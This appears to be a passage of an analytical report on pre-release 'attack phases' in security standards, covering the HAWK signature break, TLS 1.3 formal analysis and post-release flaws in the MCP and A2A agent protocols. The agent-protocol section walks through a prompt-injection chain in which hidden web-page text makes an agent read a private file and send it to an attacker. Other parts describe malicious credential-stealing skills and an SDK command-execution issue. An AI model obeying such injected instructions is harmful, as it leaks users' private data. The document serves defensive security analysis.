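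Researchers had been getting closer for two years. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that broke one of HAWK's original assumptions, and the designers amended the assumption for the second round. In May 2025 van Gent and Pulles (*HAWK*, 2025) proved that an attacker who knew one suitable symmetry could reduce the problem to a lattice of at most half the size. They had no symmetry that would work against HAWK, so the scheme stayed in the competition.

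There was also at least one false alarm. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) described an attack that would have defeated HAWK far more thoroughly if four unproven assumptions held, but they later corrected their claim.

The missing symmetry came from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain how the attack works. The entries in HAWK's matrices are built from ζ, a complex number whose powers eventually return to 1. Earlier researchers had used the symmetry that replaces ζ with 1/ζ, which did not work against HAWK. The new attack uses a different one, called τ, that replaces ζ with −ζ. For a version of HAWK with size n, such as 512, it has three steps:

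1. The attacker uses the public key to compute a new lattice of dimension n, half that of the original. One of its shortest vectors is V = B⁻¹τ(B), which measures how τ changes the secret matrix.
2. The attacker finds all n + 2 of the shortest vectors. This is the expensive part, but it only requires solving shortest-vector problems in dimension n/2 + 1.
3. A simple test for odd and even entries picks out V and −V. Either one provides the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed, and their method then produces a working key.

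For HAWK-512, the hard step is in dimension 257, whereas the designers had expected an attacker to need blocks of dimension 452. The computation needed for this kind of search grows exponentially with the dimension.

| Version | Purpose | Previous best attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates |
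| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates |

Straznickas and Weis recovered a complete HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. Attacking the versions proposed for real use was still impractical. Breaking HAWK-512 would take 2^108 gates, or about ten million years at a billion billion gates a second. But NIST's minimum was 2^143 gates, so the claim that HAWK-512 met it was false.

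Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the result as effectively halving HAWK's key strength. The exponents of the gate counts fall by only 28% and 37%. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main advantage was its small size and speed.

Anthropic says the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of AI use. One researcher, with a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, supervised a group of AI agents and mostly helped with project management. Of the two agents that worked on the key idea, one dismissed it as infeasible and the other found a way to make it work.

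Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July 2026. A researcher also posted it to NIST's public mailing list that day, and another cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, about 17 hours after the post. They had known about the attack for weeks, which makes the quick withdrawal less remarkable.

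The first two rounds also missed another problem in HAWK. Its specification claimed protection against certain attacks in which the attacker registers a specially made public key. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted this by showing that HAWK's verification procedure checks almost nothing about the key. This problem is closer to a protocol flaw than the lattice attack is. Like the missing issuer check in older versions of MCP, it affected software that followed the specification correctly.

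### Whether the process worked

Anthropic describes the HAWK result as "cryptography research working as intended". The attack came just after the third round began, well before any standard. NIST lost one of its nine candidates, but nobody was relying on HAWK, so no user had to replace anything.

The same post notes that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Daniël van Gent said that, looking back, the attack he and Ludo Pulles were developing had lacked only one modest step. On the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly applies known tools more thoroughly.

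In its report on the second round, as Straznickas and Weis quote it, NIST encouraged more work on HAWK's underlying problem in the specific number system HAWK used. NIST said earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" there. About ten weeks after HAWK advanced, it was publicly known that those techniques could be adapted to that number system.

I think both readings are fair, but they matter for different decisions. The flaw came out before anyone used HAWK, which is the important fact when deciding whether to hold a public attack phase. But it went unnoticed for about three years after submission, which matters more when deciding whether to trust a design that has survived one. The outcome also depended on timing, because if NIST had standardized HAWK before AI models became this capable, the same attack would have forced users to replace it.

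Human researchers might have found the flaw soon anyway. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later in the same week. But that person may have known by then that an attack existed, which makes finding one much easier.

HAWK also gives the speed hypothesis some support. NIST (2025) had said that any new lattice signature would need to perform significantly better than Dilithium and Falcon, offer substantial additional security properties, or both. HAWK's designers pushed for maximum efficiency, knowing that it was risky. "We went one step too far," Ducas said. A competition can expose weak designs, but its entry requirements can also encourage designers to take such risks.

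### Whether competitions reduce risk

These failure rates don't show whether NIST would have done better or worse with a closed process. Bernstein compares groups within one competition and has no comparison group of algorithms that an agency or company selected privately. He also knows of no quantitative study of how competitions affect risk. NIST argues that competitions "can focus the attention of cryptographers around the world", which is plausible but not a measurement.

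In the later survey of competitions, Bernstein argues that they are no panacea and points to problems with DES, AES and SHA-3, but he can think of "many more failures" among algorithms selected without one. Dual_EC_DRBG is an example. However, well-known failures are not a fair sample, and counting known breaks would make closed processes look better, because outsiders cannot publish attacks on designs they have never seen.

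HAWK offers better evidence about how openness helps, although it is only one case. Mythos built its attack from published work, using the reduction by van Gent and Pulles, who were studying HAWK specifically, and an algorithm that Ducas himself had published. If a small group had reviewed HAWK in private, some of that research might never have existed, and Anthropic would have had no specification to attack. But a cautious private panel might have rejected HAWK at the start because its assumptions were so new, which would have avoided this failure without finding the flaw.

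Public attackers found many serious flaws in time to keep the flawed designs out of standards, and they kept finding serious flaws for years. No one knows how many of those flaws a well-staffed private review would have caught.

### Flaws in the software

The reference software for Kyber, which NIST standardized as ML-KEM, has needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing attacks, according to the cr.yp.to blog. In a timing attack, the attacker works out secret information from differences in how long a computation takes. Most other Kyber libraries also needed patches for one of these problems, known as KyberSlash. Bernstein's tally doesn't count these problems against Kyber because it covers only the specifications.

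AES had a similar problem. Many implementations look up values in a table at positions that depend on secret data. During the competition, people claimed that these lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. Bernstein notes that the claim was wrong and that the mistake still causes security problems today.

Public attack phases catch some bugs, because attackers can also examine the submitted code. On 27 December 2017 Peter Pessl reported that Dilithium's software sometimes generated two identical secret values in a row, which let an attacker recover the key. The team committed a fix the next day, according to Schwabe. But the competition was not mainly meant to find bugs, and much of the submitted code was poor. Schwabe and several colleagues started a volunteer project, PQClean, to test and clean up the code. They found memory-safety problems in three encryption schemes and four signature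 schemes, and "unclean" code in almost every scheme they examined.

This gap matters more for agent infrastructure, because an attack phase that covered only the written protocol would miss bugs in the SDKs and tool servers that developers install. Testing that code also takes continuing work. PQClean's maintainers never managed to cover the new signature candidates and planned to archive the project in July 2026 because they no longer had time to maintain it.

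## TLS 1.3: attacking a protocol before its release

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts web traffic and lets a browser check which site it has reached. It is a closer match for an agent protocol than a cipher is, because it is a long set of rules for messages between two programs, many organizations write their own implementations, and its maintainers revise one design instead of choosing among rivals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, took the protocol over from the browser company Netscape in the mid-1990s, and an IETF working group has developed it since. Most attacks on the first three versions came after release, but for TLS 1.3 the group asked researchers to attack the drafts.

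### Patching after release

Van der Merwe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, calls the older method of developing TLS "design-release-break-patch" and the newer one "design-break-fix-release". The contrast comes from joint work with the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson. The working group published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. Few academics took part, the tools for analysing protocols were immature, and attacks seemed too impractical to need urgent changes. That view became hard to defend after a wave of attacks began in 2009.

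The patches often failed. Serge Vaudenay found that an attacker could learn encrypted data from the way a server handled bad padding, the filler at the end of a message. In TLS 1.1 the group responded by having servers take almost the same time whether the padding was good or bad. It knew that a small difference remained but did not believe anyone could exploit it, until AlFardan and Paterson did so in 2013. The definitive repair took roughly 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. Van der Merwe argues that replacing the weak construction early would have been less work overall.

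In 2009 researchers found a flaw in renegotiation, in which a client and server repeat the handshake. The handshake is the opening exchange that sets their keys. An attacker could make a server treat the attacker's messages as part of an honest client's session. The group issued a mandatory extension that tied the two handshakes together. In 2014 the Triple Handshake attack brought the problem back by combining several kinds of handshake. Researchers had published several security proofs for TLS by then, but none had fully considered how the protocol's own handshakes interacted when combined.

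Successful repairs took years to reach users. Cryptographers knew about one weakness in 1995, but it went into TLS 1.0 four years later anyway. The group removed it in version 1.1, but in 2011 two researchers turned it into a practical attack on software that still used 1.0. In February 2018, about 90% of the sites in a large survey still supported 1.0.

### Drawing researchers in

The working group published the first draft of TLS 1.3 in April 2014. It removed many of the features behind the old attacks. According to *TLS 1.3 Verification* (Blanchet, 2017), the IETF called on academics to analyse the drafts formally. Some academics also helped with the design. The seventh draft took much of its core from OPTLS, a protocol that Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had both designed and analysed. In a cipher competition, by contrast, many of the best attackers are competing with the designer.

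In February 2016, the Internet Society hosted a workshop called "TLS Ready or Not?", where researchers presented their analyses to the people writing and implementing the protocol. A smaller meeting followed in May, and a third took place alongside two academic conferences in 2017. In the 2016 slides *TLS 1.3*, Rescorla, the specification's editor, counted nine papers at the first workshop and at least three security proofs of working drafts.

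The group also changed the protocol to make it easier to analyse. Earlier versions used the same keys for application data and part of the handshake, which violated a standard assumption in security proofs. TLS 1.3 mostly separates them. Complete separation would have required a receiver to know which key to use for each incoming packet. The receiver could try both keys, but some implementations decrypt data in place, so a failed attempt would leave them in an undefined state, and copying the data first added significant overhead. The group leaned towards a compromise that still shared some keys, and researchers quickly analysed that design too. Without the implementers, the researchers might have pushed for a cleaner protocol that some software could not run efficiently.

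### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols. They wrote each step as a rule. For example, when a client in a certain state receives a certain message, it sends a reply and moves to a new state. In the model, the attacker controls the network and can read, change, block, replay or invent messages, and can also steal some participants' long-term keys. The model assumes that the encryption itself cannot be broken.

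The team then wrote down the properties that TLS should have. One was that if a server finishes a handshake having authenticated the client as Alice, then Alice took part in that handshake with that server. Tamarin assumes that the property is false and searches backwards for a sequence of steps that could have led to the violation. If it finds one, that is usually an attack. If it rules out every possibility, it has proved the property for any number of simultaneous connections. The search may never finish, so the team had to guide it with many smaller results. The work took about six person-months.

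The tenth draft met its main goals. But the working group was planning to let a server ask for a client's certificate after the handshake, including on a connection resumed with a pre-shared key, a secret saved from an earlier session. When the team added this feature to the model, they could not prove that the server would always identify the client correctly, and they found an attack instead. *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2016) describes the attack. In it, Alice is a client, Bob is a server that trusts Alice, and Charlie is a malicious server that Alice visits.

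1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each connection produces its own pre-shared key, but Charlie gives both keys the same label.
2. Alice resumes the connection with Charlie and sends a random number. Charlie uses the same number to resume the connection with Bob, then passes Bob's random number back to Alice. The two connections have different keys, but the labels and random numbers match.
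3. Charlie asks Bob for something that only Alice may have. Bob requests a certificate and a signature, and Charlie forwards the request to Alice. Alice signs a fingerprint of the handshake messages, which is the same on both connections, so Bob accepts the signature from Charlie.

Charlie could then read confidential material or send Bob false messages in Alice's name. The attack worked because Alice's signature covered nothing unique to her connection with Charlie. It did not cover the "Finished" message, a check value that each side computes with that connection's keys and sends to the other.

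*Revision 10* (Scott, 2015) reported the attack to the group's public mailing list on 31 October 2015. The message supported a change already under discussion, which would make the client's signature cover the server's Finished message. Charlie could not easily make the Finished messages match, because they depended on different pre-shared keys. The group had not known that the feature's security depended on this change, so without the report it could have dropped or weakened the change. The eleventh draft included it, and nobody had to update any deployed software.

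The issuer check in the July 2026 version of MCP guards against a similar mix-up, but MCP was already in wide use by then. Tamarin's approach suits this part of an agent protocol because honest clients and servers follow fixed steps. It suits prompt injection poorly because the model on the honest side may stop following the user's instructions. Researchers have started to apply formal analysis to MCP and A2A, though to versions already released.

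Frequent revisions made the analysis harder. On 21 February 2016, Cremers and colleagues were about halfway through proving the eleventh draft secure, and the twelfth was about to appear. Van der Merwe writes that changes often made an analysis outdated within months. NIST had avoided this problem in the first AES round by freezing the candidates, but a frozen TLS draft could not have included the repairs researchers were suggesting. The team later built a largely new model for the twenty-first draft. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues present it in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* as part of an "unprecedented joint design effort" with academics. The analysis confirmed most of the desired properties and exposed an unexpected behaviour that could weaken authentication in some implementations.

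### What the analysis missed or could not test

A proof about a specification does not cover mistakes in the code. Heartbleed and "goto fail", two notorious flaws from the years before TLS 1.3, were both in implementations, and Sullivan's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)* attributes such problems mostly to a lack of testing. Some researchers wrote TLS 1.3 code together with proofs about it, but those proofs cover only their own code. One team's version of the part that protects application data worked with Chrome and Firefox.

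The proofs also could not show how existing network equipment would react. Some middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that inspect traffic between a client and a server, mishandled connections after changes as small as a new version number or the removal of a redundant message. The working group solved this by making TLS 1.3 look like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), which replaced the original specification in July 2026, still includes this compatibility mode. The problem showed up only in tests on real networks, so the MCP maintainers had good reason to ask developers to try their release candidate on real workloads. An attack phase would not replace such testing.

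Sullivan gives the trouble with middleboxes as one reason the standard took so long. In spring 2016, Rescorla aimed to begin the last call for comments before a meeting that July. The final text, *RFC 8446* (Rescorla, 2018), came out in August 2018, four years and four months after the first draft, which is slightly less time than AES took.

The group accepted some known risks. TLS 1.3 lets a returning client send data in its first message, which saves time, but an attacker can record that message and send it again. If it contains a payment instruction, the server might carry it out twice. Researchers described one such scenario for the eighteenth draft, and the group added warnings, since it had never claimed to prevent these replays. In March 2018 it responded the same way to an attack that reveals which pre-shared keys a server recognizes. Rescorla, signing as Ekr (2018), in *draft-ietf-tls-tls13-26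 is vulnerable to externally set PSK identity enumeration*, chose to "just add a section that explains the attack".

About eight months after publication, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* presented an attack that the proofs had missed. It applies to pre-shared keys that two parties agree on outside TLS. According to nadim.computer's *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), it seemed "safe to assume" that two parties could authenticate each other with such a key, since nobody else knew it. But suppose Alice and Bob share a key and Alice's machine can act as both client and server. When Alice tries to connect to Bob, an attacker can send her messages back to her own server without ever learning the key. The server has the right key, so the handshake succeeds, and Alice's client treats the connection as one to Bob. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this on OpenSSL.

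*RFC 9257* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues), the IETF's later guidance, identifies the unstated assumption that only one client and one server know each key and "they never switch roles". It recommends either limiting each key to one client and one server or having the two sides check each other's identities, which can be included in the calculation of the key itself. Agents could easily violate this assumption, because an agent that accepts tasks from some agents and gives tasks to others plays both roles.

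Drucker and Gueron found the Selfie attack without formal tools, by noticing that one of the proofs ignored keys agreed outside TLS. *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA* (2021), from the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab, describes how Prajna Bhandary later found it with an automated analyser. Automated tools could therefore find Selfie, but someone had to include the right situation in the model. This is why outsiders who don't share the designers' assumptions are useful, even when a protocol already has several proofs.

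One passage in the standard could also be misread as permitting certificates after the handshake alongside externally agreed keys, a combination close to the one Charlie exploited. Under the correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, implementations MUST NOT combine the two.

### Who had a reason to take part

Van der Merwe writes that under the old method, academics gained most from publishing dramatic attacks on a version already in use, which left users exposed until a patch arrived. They could still publish in leading venues when they studied drafts, and most of those papers reported that the design was sound. Academics have a similar reason to study MCP, since so many people use it. But they can earn the same credit by attacking a released version, whose text won't change while they work. To draw them to a draft, the maintainers would need to publish the security properties to test,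 show that findings could change the text, and allow enough time. The TLS team needed six person-months, even with a tool well suited to the job. For a team of four, that is about six weeks of full-time work, out of the ten weeks that MCP's 2026 candidate was open.

Vendors wanted TLS 1.3 because it was faster. Google had designed a protocol in 2013 that let a returning client send data immediately, which put pressure on the working group to reduce delays. On a new connection, TLS 1.3 also saves one round trip, which can take 200 milliseconds on a mobile network. Vendors therefore had a reason to work on the drafts early. Some also supported the analysis. Scott and van der Merwe did part of theirs as interns at Mozilla, Rescorla's employer. Agent vendors also implement new versions early, as GitHub did with MCP, but mainly to offer their features sooner. A delay for security would postpone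 those features, but agent vendors could keep using the previous version in the meantime, as websites did with TLS 1.2.

The TLS working group had spent years responding to attacks with awkward patches after release. It has since set up a standing panel to advise on which changes need formal analysis. IETF's *TLS FATT* describes a public membership list, private deliberations and a contact person for each draft. However, the people doing the analysis reported difficulty getting timely responses, according to *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026). MCP's maintainers have a similar reason to find flaws early, because a released feature is hard to remove, but they lack the two decades of failed patches that persuaded the TLS group to wait for analysis.

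## Security flaws found in agent protocols after release

Researchers have attacked MCP and A2A heavily since their release, and the results give a rough idea of what an earlier attack phase could have caught. Before a release, attackers could examine the specification, the official SDKs and perhaps a few sample servers, but not the thousands of servers that other developers build afterwards, the combinations in which users connect them, or the packages that criminals upload to registries.

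The flaws fall into four classes: specification flaws, implementation flaws, composition failures and deployment errors. Deployment errors occur when someone runs sound software unsafely, for example by putting an internal server on the internet without a login. The classes overlap, and the people responsible sometimes disagree about which class a flaw belongs to.

### Flaws in the A2A specification

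*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reported eleven flaws in version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification, seventeen months after Google announced the protocol. The paper assumes that every party, including the attacker, does everything the specification requires or recommends and turns on every optional safeguard, so any attack that still works is due to a flaw in the specification.

Their tool, A2ABreak, works in four steps:

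1. Language models turn the specification into 929 short formal statements. One pass collects definitions, and another collects rules containing words such as MUST and SHOULD. The tool then checks each statement against the original text.
2. The tool keeps the 283 statements that describe a change of state, such as a task going from "submitted" to "working". It merges duplicates into a single map of 37 states and 76 transitions, from one agent discovering another to the end of a task.
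3. A model searches the map for weak points, such as a sensitive step with no permission check. A second pass tries to refute each candidate by finding a rule that already prevents the attack.
4. Three of the researchers review the surviving candidates by hand, which took them about 15 minutes or less for each.

Five searches produced 17 candidate flaws. The automated check rejected one, and the reviewers rejected a duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented. The remaining 11 were real, a precision of 73.3% among the 15 distinct candidates that reached the reviewers. The team also gives an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. The team counted only flaws that the tool had proposed, so the score treats that share as 100%, and the number of missed flaws is unknown. On 14 older protocols with known maps, the method recovered about 70% of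 the transitions.

The researchers also gave the specification to Claude Opus 4.6 without a map. In two runs it proposed nine attacks, and all failed the same checks, mostly because an existing rule prohibited them. The map clearly helped this model, but two runs are weak evidence about what newer models could do without one.

One of the two flaws the team considered most severe involves conversation contexts. An A2A agent can remember a conversation across several tasks and store its history under an identifier. Each task belongs to the client that created it, and the specification requires agents to check this, but a context has no owner. For example, a company might discuss supplier prices with an agent that also serves other customers. If another customer, properly logged in, learns the identifier and starts a new task in the same context, the agent may answer using the first company's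 history. Whatever the second customer adds can also distort the first company's later results.

Under the proposed rule, the agent would record each context's creator as its owner and refuse any message that refers to the context unless the sender is the owner or has the owner's permission. The team used Alloy, a program that searches small models of a design for violations, to confirm that A2A's existing protections allow the attack and that the new rule stops it. Long random identifiers would make the attack harder, but they are a poor substitute for a permission check. MCP needs a similar check now that its servers can pass identifiers to the model.

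The other severe flaw appears when agents pass a task along a chain. Each agent can identify only the one that contacted it, so a request for credentials can reach the user without showing which agent made it. A dishonest agent in the middle of the chain could store the credentials and reuse them. Some of the remaining flaws are simpler omissions. For example, a paused task never times out, and agents that delegate to one another in a circle can wait forever.

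One of the less convincing findings is that agents describe their own skills and nobody verifies the descriptions. A signature shows who published a description, but the description may still be false. The same is true of what most businesses say about themselves on their websites, and the proposed remedy depends on finding third parties willing to vouch for agents.

An attack phase could have caught most of these flaws, since the published text contained everything the team needed to find them. A full run of A2ABreak cost $40.97 in model fees, whereas the TLS researchers needed about six person-months to analyse one draft. The models A2ABreak used did not exist when A2A launched, so an attack phase in 2025 would have needed more human work. But a missing ownership check is a familiar mistake in web applications, and an experienced reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting it.

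Before release, the maintainers could have added the ownership rule without breaking anyone's software. The specification currently allows a client to start a new task in an existing context, and some developers may rely on this to share conversations, so adding the rule now could break their software. The researchers reported the two most severe flaws to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee is working with them on changes.

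### Flaws in official and third-party code

Attackers could also have tested the official code before release. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites, among others, three vulnerabilities from 2025 in Anthropic's MCP server for the version-control system Git. Another, in the developer tool MCP Inspector, let attackers run code remotely. An ordinary security review looks for bugs of this kind.

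Sample code can easily fall outside the scope of such a review. The *Security Policy* for Model Context Protocol's repository of reference servers describes the servers as educational examples, not production software, and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. The warning is reasonable, but developers follow the examples when building their own servers and may copy the mistakes. An attack phase that left out the examples would miss flaws that spread this way.

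Attackers can also discover that a requirement is unworkable. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitize tool outputs, meaning remove dangerous content. Zheng and colleagues sent five prompt injections through the official SDK, and all five arrived unchanged. Injections also passed through all three reference servers they tested. The researchers classify this as a clear violation of the specification. However, nobody has a reliable way to remove every malicious instruction from ordinary English, and a server that rewrote web pages to try would be less useful. Attackers could have shown this early, and the maintainers could have replaced the rule with one that developers can follow and testers can check.

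Most MCP servers come from outside developers, who write them after the protocol is available. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 live servers that use OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act on their account at another. It found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The sample was not random, because the researchers started with 2,428 OAuth servers and kept only those that let clients register automatically and could be tested from end to end.

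That automatic registration, called Dynamic Client Registration, went wrong on 115 of the 119 servers (96.6%). The errors were in the servers, but when so many developers fail at the same step, the specification is probably part of the cause. MCP began recommending automatic registration in March 2025, sixteen months before deprecating it. An attack phase in early 2025 could not have examined these servers, but testers could have asked a few developers to build servers from the draft and then attacked them, which might have shown how easily developers get registration wrong.

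### The dispute over STDIO

A dispute in April 2026 over STDIO showed how hard it can be to tell a bad design from a bug in someone's application. An MCP client uses STDIO to start a server on the user's own machine and exchange messages with it. The client's configuration contains a command that should start the server, but the SDK runs any command it finds there.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes applications that let outsiders influence this configuration, for example through a web interface or text that an agent reads. An outsider could then run programs on the machine. OX Security blamed a single flaw in the design of the official SDKs. The company sells security products, and the same announcement advertises new features in them for detecting the problem. Its figure of 150 million downloads doesn't show how many machines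 an attacker could reach. The evidence about individual products is stronger. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms, and its table lists flaws in ten products.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to OX. It considered the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for sanitizing their inputs. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes similar responses from LangChain and FastMCP, which make software for building agents, and from the code editor Cursor. Google's Gemini-CLI team said the issue was known and planned no fix in the near term.

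OX wanted the SDKs to run only approved commands or commands declared in advance in a manifest. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* objected that this would achieve little against a malicious server package. The package's author controls both the command and the program it starts, and so could move the harmful code into the program. OX's own results also raise doubts, because it found a way around the list of approved commands in Upsonic, one of the ten products. Such a list could still block some attacks in which an outsider controls only the command.

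The developers of each application therefore had to make the repairs. OX lists LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched and Upsonic as having a warning. It lists the other six, including the code editor Windsurf, only as reported. However, Tom's Hardware counted DocsGPT among the products without a patch, so its status is unclear.

Model Context Protocol's security policy now explains the boundary more clearly, with a warning that the SDK's STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". A malicious local server can already run any code because the user's client has started it. Anthropic's position makes sense when someone knowingly installs a server, since any installed program can do harm, but it is less satisfactory when developers of ten products have made similar mistakes.

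An attack phase before MCP's launch would not have found the bugs in those products, because their MCP features did not exist yet. But to invite attacks on STDIO, Anthropic would have had to state who may set the command and what protection the SDK provides. Anthropic might well have kept the same design, but attackers could have challenged these claims, and developers would have known which checks they had to write themselves.

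### Failures that appear only in combination

Zheng and colleagues built a tool called AgentThread to study how protocols interact. In June 2026 they reported on MCP, A2A and three less prominent protocols. They turned each specification into a formal model and had a program search for sequences of up to twelve operations that led to an unsafe state. Where possible, they replayed those sequences on real software.

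They applied eleven security checks to the five protocols and found 35 problems in the specifications. They also ran 80 tests on SDKs, reference servers and combinations of the two, which confirmed 12 of the 35 problems. Then they modelled eight pairings, such as MCP with A2A or one MCP server with another. Of 43 security checks on these pairings, 30 failed in ways that did not show up in either part alone. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presented an earlier version of the work in March, with fewer tests and pairings.

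These totals depend on checks that the researchers chose themselves, and a failure counts as a violation only where a specification uses the word MUST. Many of the other failures are missing features that the designers never promised, such as a complete record of every action. The 30 combination failures come mainly from the models, because the team tested software for only two of the eight pairings.

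Their main example, taken from the security company Snyk, works much like the web page about otters that tricks an agent into emailing invoices. An agent has access to two MCP servers. One fetches web pages, and the other converts files to Markdown, a simple text format, and can read files on the user's machine. The user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction and uses the second server to read a private file, then uses the first to send the contents to the attacker.

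Someone who tested either server alone could find nothing wrong. Preventing the theft requires stopping fetched web content from triggering a file read followed by an outgoing message. The application running the agent has access to that whole sequence, while neither server does, but Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol assigned responsibility for security between connected servers.

Responsibility was often unclear even within one protocol. In 18 of the 32 gaps the team traced, the specification assigned someone a duty but the SDK had no way to carry it out. Model Context Protocol now has a Security Interest Group that receives reports of new threats and passes them to the group responsible, but there may be no group responsible for a failure between two servers.

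Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated prompt injection through outside content in 2023, the year before MCP's release, so an attack phase was not needed to discover this type of attack. Organizers of an attack phase could instead have built a test application with several servers and measured how often attackers got data out of it. If attackers had often succeeded, the maintainers would have been under pressure to decide what the application must do, such as ask the user before sending out anything from a private file.

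No public attack phase could test every combination of servers, since even 100 servers make 4,950 pairs, but Zheng and colleagues found the same few patterns in most of their pairings. In one, an intermediary hides where content or authority came from. In another, two protocols have different rules about consent, and the software between them doesn't account for the difference. Testing a few carefully chosen combinations could therefore reveal many flaws, although users will keep connecting new tools in ways that no tester expected.

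### Servers open to the internet

Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, reports in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% of 414 tested MCP servers had no OAuth. This is not the share of all MCP servers that are open to anyone, because a server without OAuth may require an API key instead, and Padilla deliberately tested only servers that were reachable without logging in. Some servers did let anyone use their tools without credentials, and in the one scan that counted them, they made up 106 of 464 servers, or 23%.

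Zhou and colleagues examined a larger sample of 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% had no authentication. Most of the open servers they checked were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which its owners had put online without a login by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

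Padilla also reported 68 vulnerabilities in server code, each confirmed by hand. Outsiders could not yet check most of them, because only 19 were public at the time of writing. The other 49 were still within a 90-day repair period. Finding the responsible developer can also be difficult. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 had disappeared three days later, and some may have returned at a new address with the same flaw.

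An attack phase before release cannot find servers that their owners later misconfigure, but it could test the default settings. According to Padilla, MCP's designers first had local servers in mind, and the standard setup tool still creates a remote server with no authentication. The first MCP specification did not require authentication. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth rules for remote servers, but authentication remained optional. A tester could have followed the official instructions, put the resulting server online and tried to use it without credentials.

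Padilla proposes that the SDKs turn authentication on for remote servers unless the developer explicitly turns it off. Such a change is much easier to make before release. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis also once accepted network connections without a login by default, and Padilla notes that fixing this later meant changing many installations.

### Malicious skills

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. Users of the OpenClaw agent can download skills from a public registry called ClawHub. In early February 2026, security researchers exposed an attack campaign on the registry and named it ClawHavoc. They traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and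 the keys that give access to AI models.

Publishing a skill required only one file and an account more than a week old. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, and inflated their own download counts and ratings to rank above the skills they imitated. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) therefore treats a registry's rules for admitting and ranking skills as part of an agent's security.

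Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary widely. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* cites reports that up to 47% of ClawHub skills are malicious or have security problems. An earlier audit of 31,132 skills, described in *SkillProbe* (2026), found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or about 0.16%. The higher figures include careless skills as well as malicious ones, so they are a poor measure of how many are malicious. The lowest figure leaves out any malicious skills whose behaviour the researchers did not confirm.

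ClawHub has since added automatic scanning, which *SkillProbe* says happens after publication. *After the Party* (2026) cautions that having a scanner does not show that the scanner works.

An attack phase can test the registry, though it cannot catch a malicious skill that nobody has uploaded yet. Before launch, the organizers could challenge people to get a harmless test skill past the scanner and to the top of the search results. ClawHub's original rules would probably have failed this test quickly. OX Security ran a similar test on registries of MCP servers during its STDIO research, and nine of the eleven it tried accepted its test package.

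Passing such a test would give only temporary reassurance, because attackers can keep changing their malicious skills until one gets through. A registry also has to act on reports after it opens. The platforms removed all 157 confirmed malicious skills once the researchers reported them.

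## Smart-contract audits, contests and bounties

A smart contract holds money on a blockchain and pays it out according to its code. Anyone can call its functions, and nobody can change the code once it is in place (*PoCo*, 2025). An attacker who finds a flaw can therefore profit at once by sending a request that makes the contract pay too much. On 3 November 2025, attackers took $128.64 million from the trading service Balancer in under 30 minutes (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, 2025).

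Some projects can pause their contracts in an emergency, but they rarely do it in time. *SoK* (2022) surveys attacks on decentralized finance (DeFi), or financial services built from smart contracts. Of the 183 victims it covers, 87 had a pause function. Only 51 of those used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

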